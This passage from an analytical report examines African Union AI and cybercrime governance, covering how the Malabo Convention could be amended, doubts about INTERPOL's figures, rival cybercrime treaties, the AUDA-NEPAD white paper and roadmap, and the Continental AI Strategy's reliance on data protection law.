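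Once adopted, an amendment would still have to enter into force under the same rule as the convention itself. Read literally, Article 36 would require another fifteen ratifications. The convention has 16 parties, so nearly all of them would have to agree, and the first fifteen ratifications took almost nine years. Under general treaty law, an amendment normally binds only the states that accept it, so some parties could be following the old text while others followed the new one. The protocols that the Data Policy Framework recommended would probably need ratification too.

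The idea of revising the convention dates back to at least 2023, when it entered into force. A timeline in Diplo's *The Malabo Convention* (2024) has a one-word entry for that year, "Revisionists". Neither this timeline nor Naliaka's account of the Kenyan brief mentions a formal proposal under Article 37.

Chatham House suggests that the AU write model legislation, shared definitions and guidance notes to help its members carry out the UN's new cybercrime convention. The same tools could update how states apply the Malabo Convention without amending it. For example, a model law on automated decisions could specify how much a human reviewer must do before a lender refuses a loan. The model law would not be binding, but a parliament could adopt it within months.

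### Is the treaty out of date?

The drafters finished the Malabo Convention in 2014, long before generative AI became widely available. Whitehead (2026), in *INTERPOL Ties AI to 55% of African Cybercrime*, calls it the "harder problem" that the continent's treaties predate the technology. According to Chatham House, several African countries said they supported the UN convention during the negotiations partly because they considered the Malabo Convention inadequate.

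The convention does not mention AI, but this matters less for most crimes than for new kinds of harm that AI makes easy. Fraud is still an offence when a chatbot writes the email, and so is breaking into a computer when software chooses the target. INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026) describes blackmailers who use a victim's social media photographs to fabricate sexual images. The convention covers computer-generated images of children, but it has no specific offence for sharing intimate images of adults without consent. INTERPOL adds that some African countries leave the creation of deepfakes out of their definitions of cybercrime, which makes it harder for one country to help another investigate.

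An amendment could deal with gaps like these, but one that listed AI techniques would soon be as dated as the convention's rules for databases. Rules about harms, such as sharing fabricated sexual images or impersonating someone to obtain money, should last longer.

### The argument about readiness

In *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (allAfrica, 2026), Fundi Skweyiya-Gushu argues that Africa has enough legal frameworks but lacks institutions that can act on them. A single fraud may leave evidence with a mobile-money company, a bank, a telephone operator and a cryptocurrency exchange in several countries, and a treaty does not make any of them respond quickly. Skweyiya-Gushu proposes a regular continental exercise, modelled on NATO's Locked Shields, in which police, regulators and companies would practise responding to attacks on power grids or payment systems, and accepts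 that investigators also need lawful powers, admissible evidence and safeguards.

The essay opens with INTERPOL's most quoted figures, that AI was involved in 55% of reported cybercrimes in Africa and that losses rose from $192 million to $484 million, but both are less reliable than they seem.

INTERPOL surveyed 49 African member countries and received 36 replies, with response rates of 94% in West Africa but only 56% in East Africa. INTERPOL asked how often AI appeared in cases, and the answers included "occasionally" (47%) and "frequently" (8%). These percentages match 17 and three of the 36 countries, so together they almost certainly mean that 20 countries saw criminals use AI at least occasionally. INTERPOL (2026) added them and announced that AI was "enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes", but the survey did not count crimes, and the share involving AI could be much smaller.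 INTERPOL also does not define AI involvement, so a scam message translated by a chatbot could count as much as a deepfake video.

The report attributes the loss figures to Microsoft, but they closely match the results of two police operations. INTERPOL's *Major cybercrime operation nets 1,006 suspects* (2024) links the first Operation Serengeti, in September and October 2024, to more than 35,000 victims and nearly $193 million in losses worldwide. New Lines Magazine's *Inside Operation Serengeti 2.0 and Africa’s War on Cybercrime* gives 88,000 victims and nearly $485 million for the second operation, in 2025. The 2026 assessment gives 35,000 victims for the first year and 87,000 for the second. If the figures come from these operations, the increase reflects which cases the police pursued rather than how much Africans lost. One Zambian investment fraud accounted for about $300 million of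 the second operation's total, and losses would have fallen slightly without it. The real total is probably much larger, since the same assessment estimates direct damage of at least $5 billion in 2025.

INTERPOL's findings on police capacity are better evidence for the essay's argument, because police forces know what equipment and staff they have. Of the agencies surveyed, 94% reported too few digital forensics tools, and only 17% of countries had a cybercrime unit of more than 100 people. By contrast, 83% of countries had dedicated cybercrime laws, and 61% rated their legal frameworks satisfactory or better. Even so, 31% called for urgent legal reform, particularly on digital evidence, cross-border data access and AI-facilitated fraud.

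Operation Serengeti 2.0 also supports the case for readiness. Investigators from 18 African countries and the United Kingdom took part between June and August 2025, after workshops on cryptocurrency, ransomware and online research. INTERPOL's *African authorities dismantle massive cybercrime and fraud networks, recover millions* (2025) reports that the operation led to 1,209 arrests, recovered $97.4 million and dismantled 11,432 pieces of malicious infrastructure. Angolan authorities closed 25 illegal cryptocurrency mines and seized equipment worth more than $37 million. The 2026 assessment gives only 120 arrests, in three countries, but the 2025 announcement is more detailed and names every participant.

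According to the AU's 2024 list, only seven of the 18 African participants were parties to the Malabo Convention: Angola, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Mauritius, Rwanda, Senegal and Zambia. The other eleven included Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, so police can evidently carry out raids and share intelligence through INTERPOL even when their governments have not joined the treaty.

Arrests still depend on national law. New Lines Magazine reports that Zambia used a cyber security act passed only months earlier to dismantle a scam centre. Critics objected to the act's vague offence of publishing "false information" and its broad surveillance powers. Zambia has been party to the convention since 2021, but its commitment under the treaty to respect rights did not prevent the dispute.

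The essay's argument is strong for police work within a country and weaker for cases that cross borders. In INTERPOL's survey, 89% of respondents named cross-border cooperation as the greatest barrier to successful investigations, and half reported serious difficulties in cases involving several jurisdictions, partly because definitions of cybercrime differ. More training would not remove that obstacle, and ratifying the present convention would do little to remove it because the convention lacks rules on jurisdiction and extradition. The argument also concerns only crime, and an exercise for police and banks would not help a trader refused a loan by an algorithm.

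### Malabo, Budapest or the UN

Governments that mainly want help with cross-border investigations can consider two other treaties. The older is the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention, known as the Budapest Convention, which 13 African countries have ratified. Its main attraction is that it connects investigators to countries in Europe and North America where technology companies hold much of the evidence. Morocco, which has not signed the Malabo Convention, joined in 2018 and later signed a protocol on electronic evidence. However, INTERPOL finds that African parties use the treaty's round-the-clock contact network inconsistently.

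The UN Convention against Cybercrime opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. African governments had more influence over this treaty, since Algeria chaired the committee that drafted it. It also provides for technical assistance to developing countries. Twenty-one African states signed within two days, as many as had signed the Malabo Convention in ten years.

The Malabo Convention showed that signing a treaty is easier than ratifying it. By mid-2026, Overheid.nl's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty, listed 22 African signatories but no African ratifications. Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified the UN convention, which needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. Egypt, Morocco, Algeria, Tanzania and Uganda had signed it without joining the Malabo Convention, while Kenya and Ethiopia had signed neither.

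States can join more than one of these treaties. Ghana, for example, is a party to the Malabo and Budapest conventions and has signed the UN treaty. Chatham House says much of the UN text draws on the Budapest Convention, so a country that has adapted its laws to one should find the other easier to implement. But each treaty takes up the time of the same small group of government lawyers and police, so a government with few staff has good reason to start with the one that gives its investigators the most help abroad.

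Joining the Budapest and UN conventions instead of the Malabo Convention leaves a gap in AI policy, because only the Malabo Convention obliges states to regulate how companies use personal data in general. The other two deal with crime and electronic evidence. A state that joined only those two could prosecute someone who used a deepfake to empty a bank account, but it would have no treaty obligation to regulate the bank's own credit-scoring system.

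## The AI white paper of 2024 and the AI policy that followed

Two AU bodies have written policy specifically for AI. AUDA-NEPAD, the development agency, published a white paper in 2024 and a roadmap in 2025. The AU Commission drafted the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), which the Executive Council endorsed in Accra in July 2024. The continental strategy is not binding, and neither is the digital strategy of 2020. The white paper and the roadmap have even less authority because they are expert advice.

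### The expert panel and its white paper

In December 2016, Nkosazana Dlamini Zuma, then chairperson of the AU Commission, appointed ten experts to the African Union High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies (APET). The panel advises the AU and its member states, and AUDA-NEPAD staff provide most of its secretariat. The panel and secretariat worked with more than 20 AI researchers and practitioners to write *Regulation and Responsible Adoption of AI in Africa*, a white paper published by AUDA-NEPAD (2024). The outside experts mattered because the panel covers all emerging technologies and only one of its members, the biomedical engineer William Wasswa, is also listed among the AI experts.

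Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) supported work on the white paper. According to IDRC's *Towards an Africa-wide strategy for artificial intelligence*, the paper was also meant as a template for countries that needed help with their own policies, and AUDA-NEPAD planned to collect comments on it for several months. The published text is dated April 2024 at the top and June 2023 inside. No AU organ appears to have adopted it, although its opening pages call it a "Continental Strategy". It is separate from AUDA-NEPAD's June 2024 paper on AI and the future of work.

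Critics complained in 2013 that the draft Malabo Convention copied richer countries' laws, and the same complaint could be made about the 2024 white paper. Its introduction repeats a passage from the European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI about the continent's "strong attachment to values and the rule of law", replacing Europe with Africa. That does little harm, but the borrowed numbers are more misleading. The chapter on skills proposes African "superclusters" of companies and universities, modelled on a Canadian programme. It then describes five of them as already selected, with more than 450 businesses and up to $950 million over five years. These figures are not an African budget but match those Canada announced for its own programme in 2018, with Canadian dollars changed to US dollars.

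### Skills, data and money

The white paper proposes ways to improve skills on a continent where, according to an estimate it cites, 87% of children cannot read and understand a simple text by the age of ten. APET wants schools to teach digital skills early, universities to expand AI research, and governments to retrain teachers. Translation and speech software would help young children learn in their mother tongue. An "African Code" programme would introduce 11 million people to coding by March 2030, and a new African AI Research Institute would work across several countries on both the technology and its legal and ethical problems.

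The paper acknowledges that AI will destroy some jobs but predicts that it will create others, and cites Kenya's experience with mobile money as an encouraging example. Kenyan banks lost about 6,000 jobs between 2014 and 2017, while the number of mobile-payment agents grew by almost 70,000. The comparison leaves out pay, and an agent's commission may be far below a bank salary. Mobile money also needed people on high streets to exchange cash, whereas a chatbot that answers a bank's customers creates no such need.

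On infrastructure, AUDA-NEPAD recommends national data strategies, open data platforms and data centres that run on renewable energy. It recognises that data centres are impractical without reliable electricity and enough customers. Its position on data localisation resembles that of the Data Policy Framework. It warns that requirements to store data locally could help governments justify mass surveillance, and it would rather regulate how organisations look after data than argue about who owns it. It still wants more data stored in African facilities, partly so that African law applies to it.

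The main financial proposal is an African Union AI Fund of $100 million over five years, with 70% for start-ups and 30% for research. That is $20 million a year, or less than $400,000 for each member state if the AU divided it equally. A fund of that size could support a few dozen young companies, but it could not pay for the computing infrastructure the paper calls for. The paper separately proposes that African governments commit more than $500 million to AI research and enterprise. It also recommends tax cuts and an institute for digital entrepreneurs.

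The AU or AUDA-NEPAD would set up a Strategy Committee for AI Partnerships and the Economy to bring African and foreign organisations together and evaluate AI activities across the continent. The evaluation would be more credible if a separate body did it, because a committee that arranges partnerships has an obvious reason to judge them favourably.

### Regulation in the white paper

Most of the regulatory advice is for national governments. APET advises each to adopt an AI strategy, pass strong data protection laws, and establish ways to audit AI systems and explain their decisions. It also encourages states to create AI agencies or task forces, and independent human rights and data protection bodies that can hold social media companies to account. Companies could use self-assessment tools to check their compliance with ethical standards. Makers of AI products for children would work under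 a legal framework with common safeguards. The executive summary sets no deadlines for these measures.

APET recommends new AI laws but points out that existing ones already apply. It gives the data protection rules of Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria as examples, since they cover AI systems that use personal data. The Continental AI Strategy later made a similar point about a wider range of laws.

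The white paper is inconsistent about risk. It says in one passage that AI can make "unbiased decisions", but warns in another that algorithms can discriminate by using information such as location or education as a substitute for a protected characteristic. The warning has better support. The paper describes a review that found that Harambee, a South African youth employment programme that uses AI, did not address algorithmic transparency, fairness or bias. Because apartheid planning still leaves many marginalised people far from jobs and schools, an algorithm that uses applicants' addresses may partly sort them by race.

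The white paper's treatment of facial recognition is harder to defend. Its examples of useful AI partnerships include Uganda's Huawei surveillance system and Zimbabwe's plan for nationwide facial recognition with the Chinese company CloudWalk, but it discusses no safeguards for either in that passage. The Malabo Convention, ten years older, at least requires prior authorisation for most processing of biometric data.

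### The roadmap for 2025–2030

APET also prepared a roadmap. AUDA-NEPAD's draft, dated February 2024, covered 2024 to 2033 and was subtitled "Contributing towards a continental AU strategy on AI". A disclaimer said that the draft's conclusions were the authors' own and did not necessarily represent the views of the agency or of member states. By the time AUDA-NEPAD issued the later version in February 2025, the Executive Council had endorsed the Commission's strategy. The new roadmap ends in 2030, as the strategy does, and describes itself as a "complementary resource" that turns the strategy into practical steps.

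The roadmap sets out a sequence of work, which the white paper's summary lacks. Between 2025 and 2027, states and AU bodies are to establish regulatory structures, run pilot projects and expand AI education. From 2028 to 2030, they are to extend AI across the main economic sectors and strengthen regulation. The roadmap also proposes certification standards, an AI Governance Advisory Council to advise on ethics and risk, an AU AI Investment Fund, and a dashboard to track each state's progress. It links AI policy to the AfCFTA's digital trade protocol.

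AUDA-NEPAD expects the dashboard to help ensure compliance with ethical frameworks. A dashboard can embarrass governments that fall behind, but neither it nor an advisory council can compel them to act. AUDA-NEPAD's plans also risk duplicating the Continental AI Strategy, which already provides for an advisory board, a regional AI fund and a web dashboard. Unless the two AU bodies merge their plans, member states with few AI officials will have to report twice on the same work.

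### How the Commission wrote its own strategy

The Commission's work goes back to 2019, when communications ministers meeting in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, asked member states to form a working group on AI. The group was to study a common African position, a programme for building skills, and a think tank to assess projects. In November 2023, ministers in Addis Ababa approved a conceptual framework for a continental strategy. The Executive Council endorsed the framework at its next session and told the Commission to speed up work on the full strategy. After online consultations in April 2024, with technical support from UNESCO, the Commission had a strategy ready for the Council's session of 18 and 19 July.

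AUDA-NEPAD took part in the Commission's task force, and three AUDA-NEPAD staff members are thanked in the strategy. Neither they nor anyone else thanked there appears among the white paper's authors, secretariat or experts. The strategy summarises a 2021 report on AI by APET and AUDA-NEPAD (p. 19) but does not cite the white paper.

This makes it difficult to show that the Commission took anything directly from the white paper. Both texts call for national AI strategies, regulatory sandboxes, AI teaching in schools, better technology for African languages and attention to the rights of gig workers, but many of these ideas were already in circulation. For example, Smart Africa's 2021 blueprint covered skills, infrastructure and regulation, and both texts draw on UNESCO's work on AI ethics. The task force could have passed on ideas from the white paper, but the strategy acknowledges only the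 influence of the 2021 report.

Unlike the white paper, the strategy has no $100 million fund, only a regional fund of unspecified size and two forums on finance by 2030. It would list existing centres and designate some as centres of excellence instead of founding a research institute. APET lists the idea that robots will conquer humanity among myths about AI, whereas the strategy would have the Commission lead Africa's participation in debates about "future planetary and existential risks of AI" (p. 58).

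### What the strategy takes from earlier frameworks

The Continental AI Strategy lists the Malabo Convention, the Digital Transformation Strategy and the Data Policy Framework together on page 23, but uses them to very different degrees.

The Malabo Convention contributes least. Page 23 gives only the dates of its adoption and entry into force. On page 57, the African Union proposes a regional instrument for moving AI data across borders, which should be consistent with the convention and the Data Policy Framework. Unlike the 2020 strategy and the 2022 framework, the AI strategy does not call on states to ratify the convention. It also does not mention the convention's ban on solely automated decisions. This omission is strange because the African Union argues on page 21 that people need legal protection against algorithmic bias beyond what data protection provides. The ban would not prevent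 all bias, but it would at least involve a person in the decision.

On page 29, the Commission promises to bring AI into the "core sectors outlined in the Digital Transformation Strategy", and names agriculture, education, health, climate change and natural resources, and peace and security. Only agriculture, education and health were among that strategy's six priority sectors in 2020. The Commission left out both industry and the trade and finance sector, and dealt with government services separately. This revision of the list makes sense for a continent exposed to drought and conflict.

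The Data Policy Framework has the most influence on the strategy, which makes it the basis for national laws on personal data and for policies on sharing non-personal data with AI developers (pp. 45–46). The framework's tension between protecting personal data and supplying data to train AI carries over to the strategy. The strategy leaves data localisation to national data strategies, so it does not settle the disagreement between the 2020 and 2022 documents.

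The strategy's most practical advice, on pages 32 and 33, is that before writing new AI laws, governments should enact and fully implement the laws that already bear on AI, then review whether amendments could prevent AI-related harm. It lists nine kinds of law, including data protection, cyber security, consumer protection, competition and intellectual property. Governments should look for gaps only after this review, with help from the AU and regional communities. Its examples are protection for gig and platform workers, standards for public purchases of AI systems, and approval of AI used as a medical device.

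In the Accra loan refusal, other laws could supplement data protection. Consumer law could require the lender to explain its loan terms, and competition law could stop a mobile-money company from denying payment data to rival lenders. Parliament could settle the question of human review by amending the data protection act. None of these measures requires an AI act. The strategy also promises, on page 35, model AI legislation that states can adapt, which would help parliaments with few specialist drafters.

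### From strategy to action in 2026

The Commission planned to set up governance frameworks, an advisory board and funding in a preparatory phase from 2025 to the end of 2026. It would then review the strategy in 2027 and begin its core projects in 2028.

In February 2026, Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, became AU Champion for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Health. A champion promotes a subject among other heads of state but cannot make rules for them. Abiy could begin by having Ethiopia join the Malabo Convention, which it had not done as of July 2024.

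The AU's Peace and Security Council, which deals with conflicts, followed on 16 April with communiqué 1339 on AI. Member states agreed in the Council's founding protocol to carry out its decisions, so any commitments it words as decisions are firmer than those in an endorsed strategy.

The East African Community had a draft AI strategy by November. Regional communities may find it easier than the AU to agree on common rules, but the East African Community cannot use the Malabo Convention as shared law because only one of its eight members, Rwanda, was a party to it in July 2024. A common East African approach would have to start from national data protection laws and the community's own agreements.

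### Is data law enough?

There is a good practical case for governing AI mainly through data protection law. The African Union reports that the number of African countries with such a law more than doubled in the decade before the strategy. Many of these countries have a regulator that can investigate complaints, and a new AI authority would compete with it for the same few lawyers and engineers. Data protection law also applies whatever technology a company uses, so a lender cannot escape it by replacing a simple scoring formula with a neural network. These laws already exist, whereas a new AI treaty could take as long as the Malabo Convention did.

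The objection is that data law protects people only when someone processes information about them, so it leaves out much of the risk from general-purpose models, the effects of AI on work, and military AI.

Existing law partly covers general-purpose models, which can write text, produce images or generate code for many uses. A developer that trains one on personal data in Ghana must follow Ghanaian data law. But the Malabo Convention's territorial limits would make it hard to use against a company that trains its model in the United States. The convention also does little about a model that helps someone plan a cyberattack without using any personal data.

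The Commission's strategy lists fraud, cyberattacks, synthetic media and threats to critical infrastructure among the dangers of generative AI (p. 53). It proposes an independent regional AI Ethics Board to review applications from research groups that want to build "novel, large-scale AI systems" with significant effects on African societies (p. 35). This proposal is more ambitious than anything in the earlier AU frameworks, but the strategy sets no size threshold and gives the board no power to refuse an application. The strategy also acknowledges that Africa lacks the computers to train large models, so most of the developers concerned are abroad and have no reason to apply. The board would have much more influence if African governments agreed to buy only from developers that had passed its review.

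Protection for workers is a larger gap. Data law could help a driver whose account a ride-hailing app closes automatically, if national law included the Malabo Convention's ban on solely automated decisions. It would not help a call-centre worker whose employer replaces the whole department with software. The African Union mentions protection for platform workers, and on page 48 it calls for research and national policies on changes in the labour market, but it omits labour law from its list of nine kinds of existing law to apply and amend. This omission weakens its advice to begin with existing law, because rules on dismissal, pay and collective bargaining are the obvious place to start protecting workers.

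The objection is strongest for military AI. A drone that identifies vehicles may process no personal data, and a data protection authority cannot supervise an army's choice of targets. The strategy warns about autonomous weapons and about AI systems that wrongly predict an attack and so provoke one (p. 54). It proposes an expert group, more research and a stronger African presence in international talks. It also cites a 2021 resolution of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights that calls on states to keep AI under human control, but it sets no rule applying that principle to weapons.
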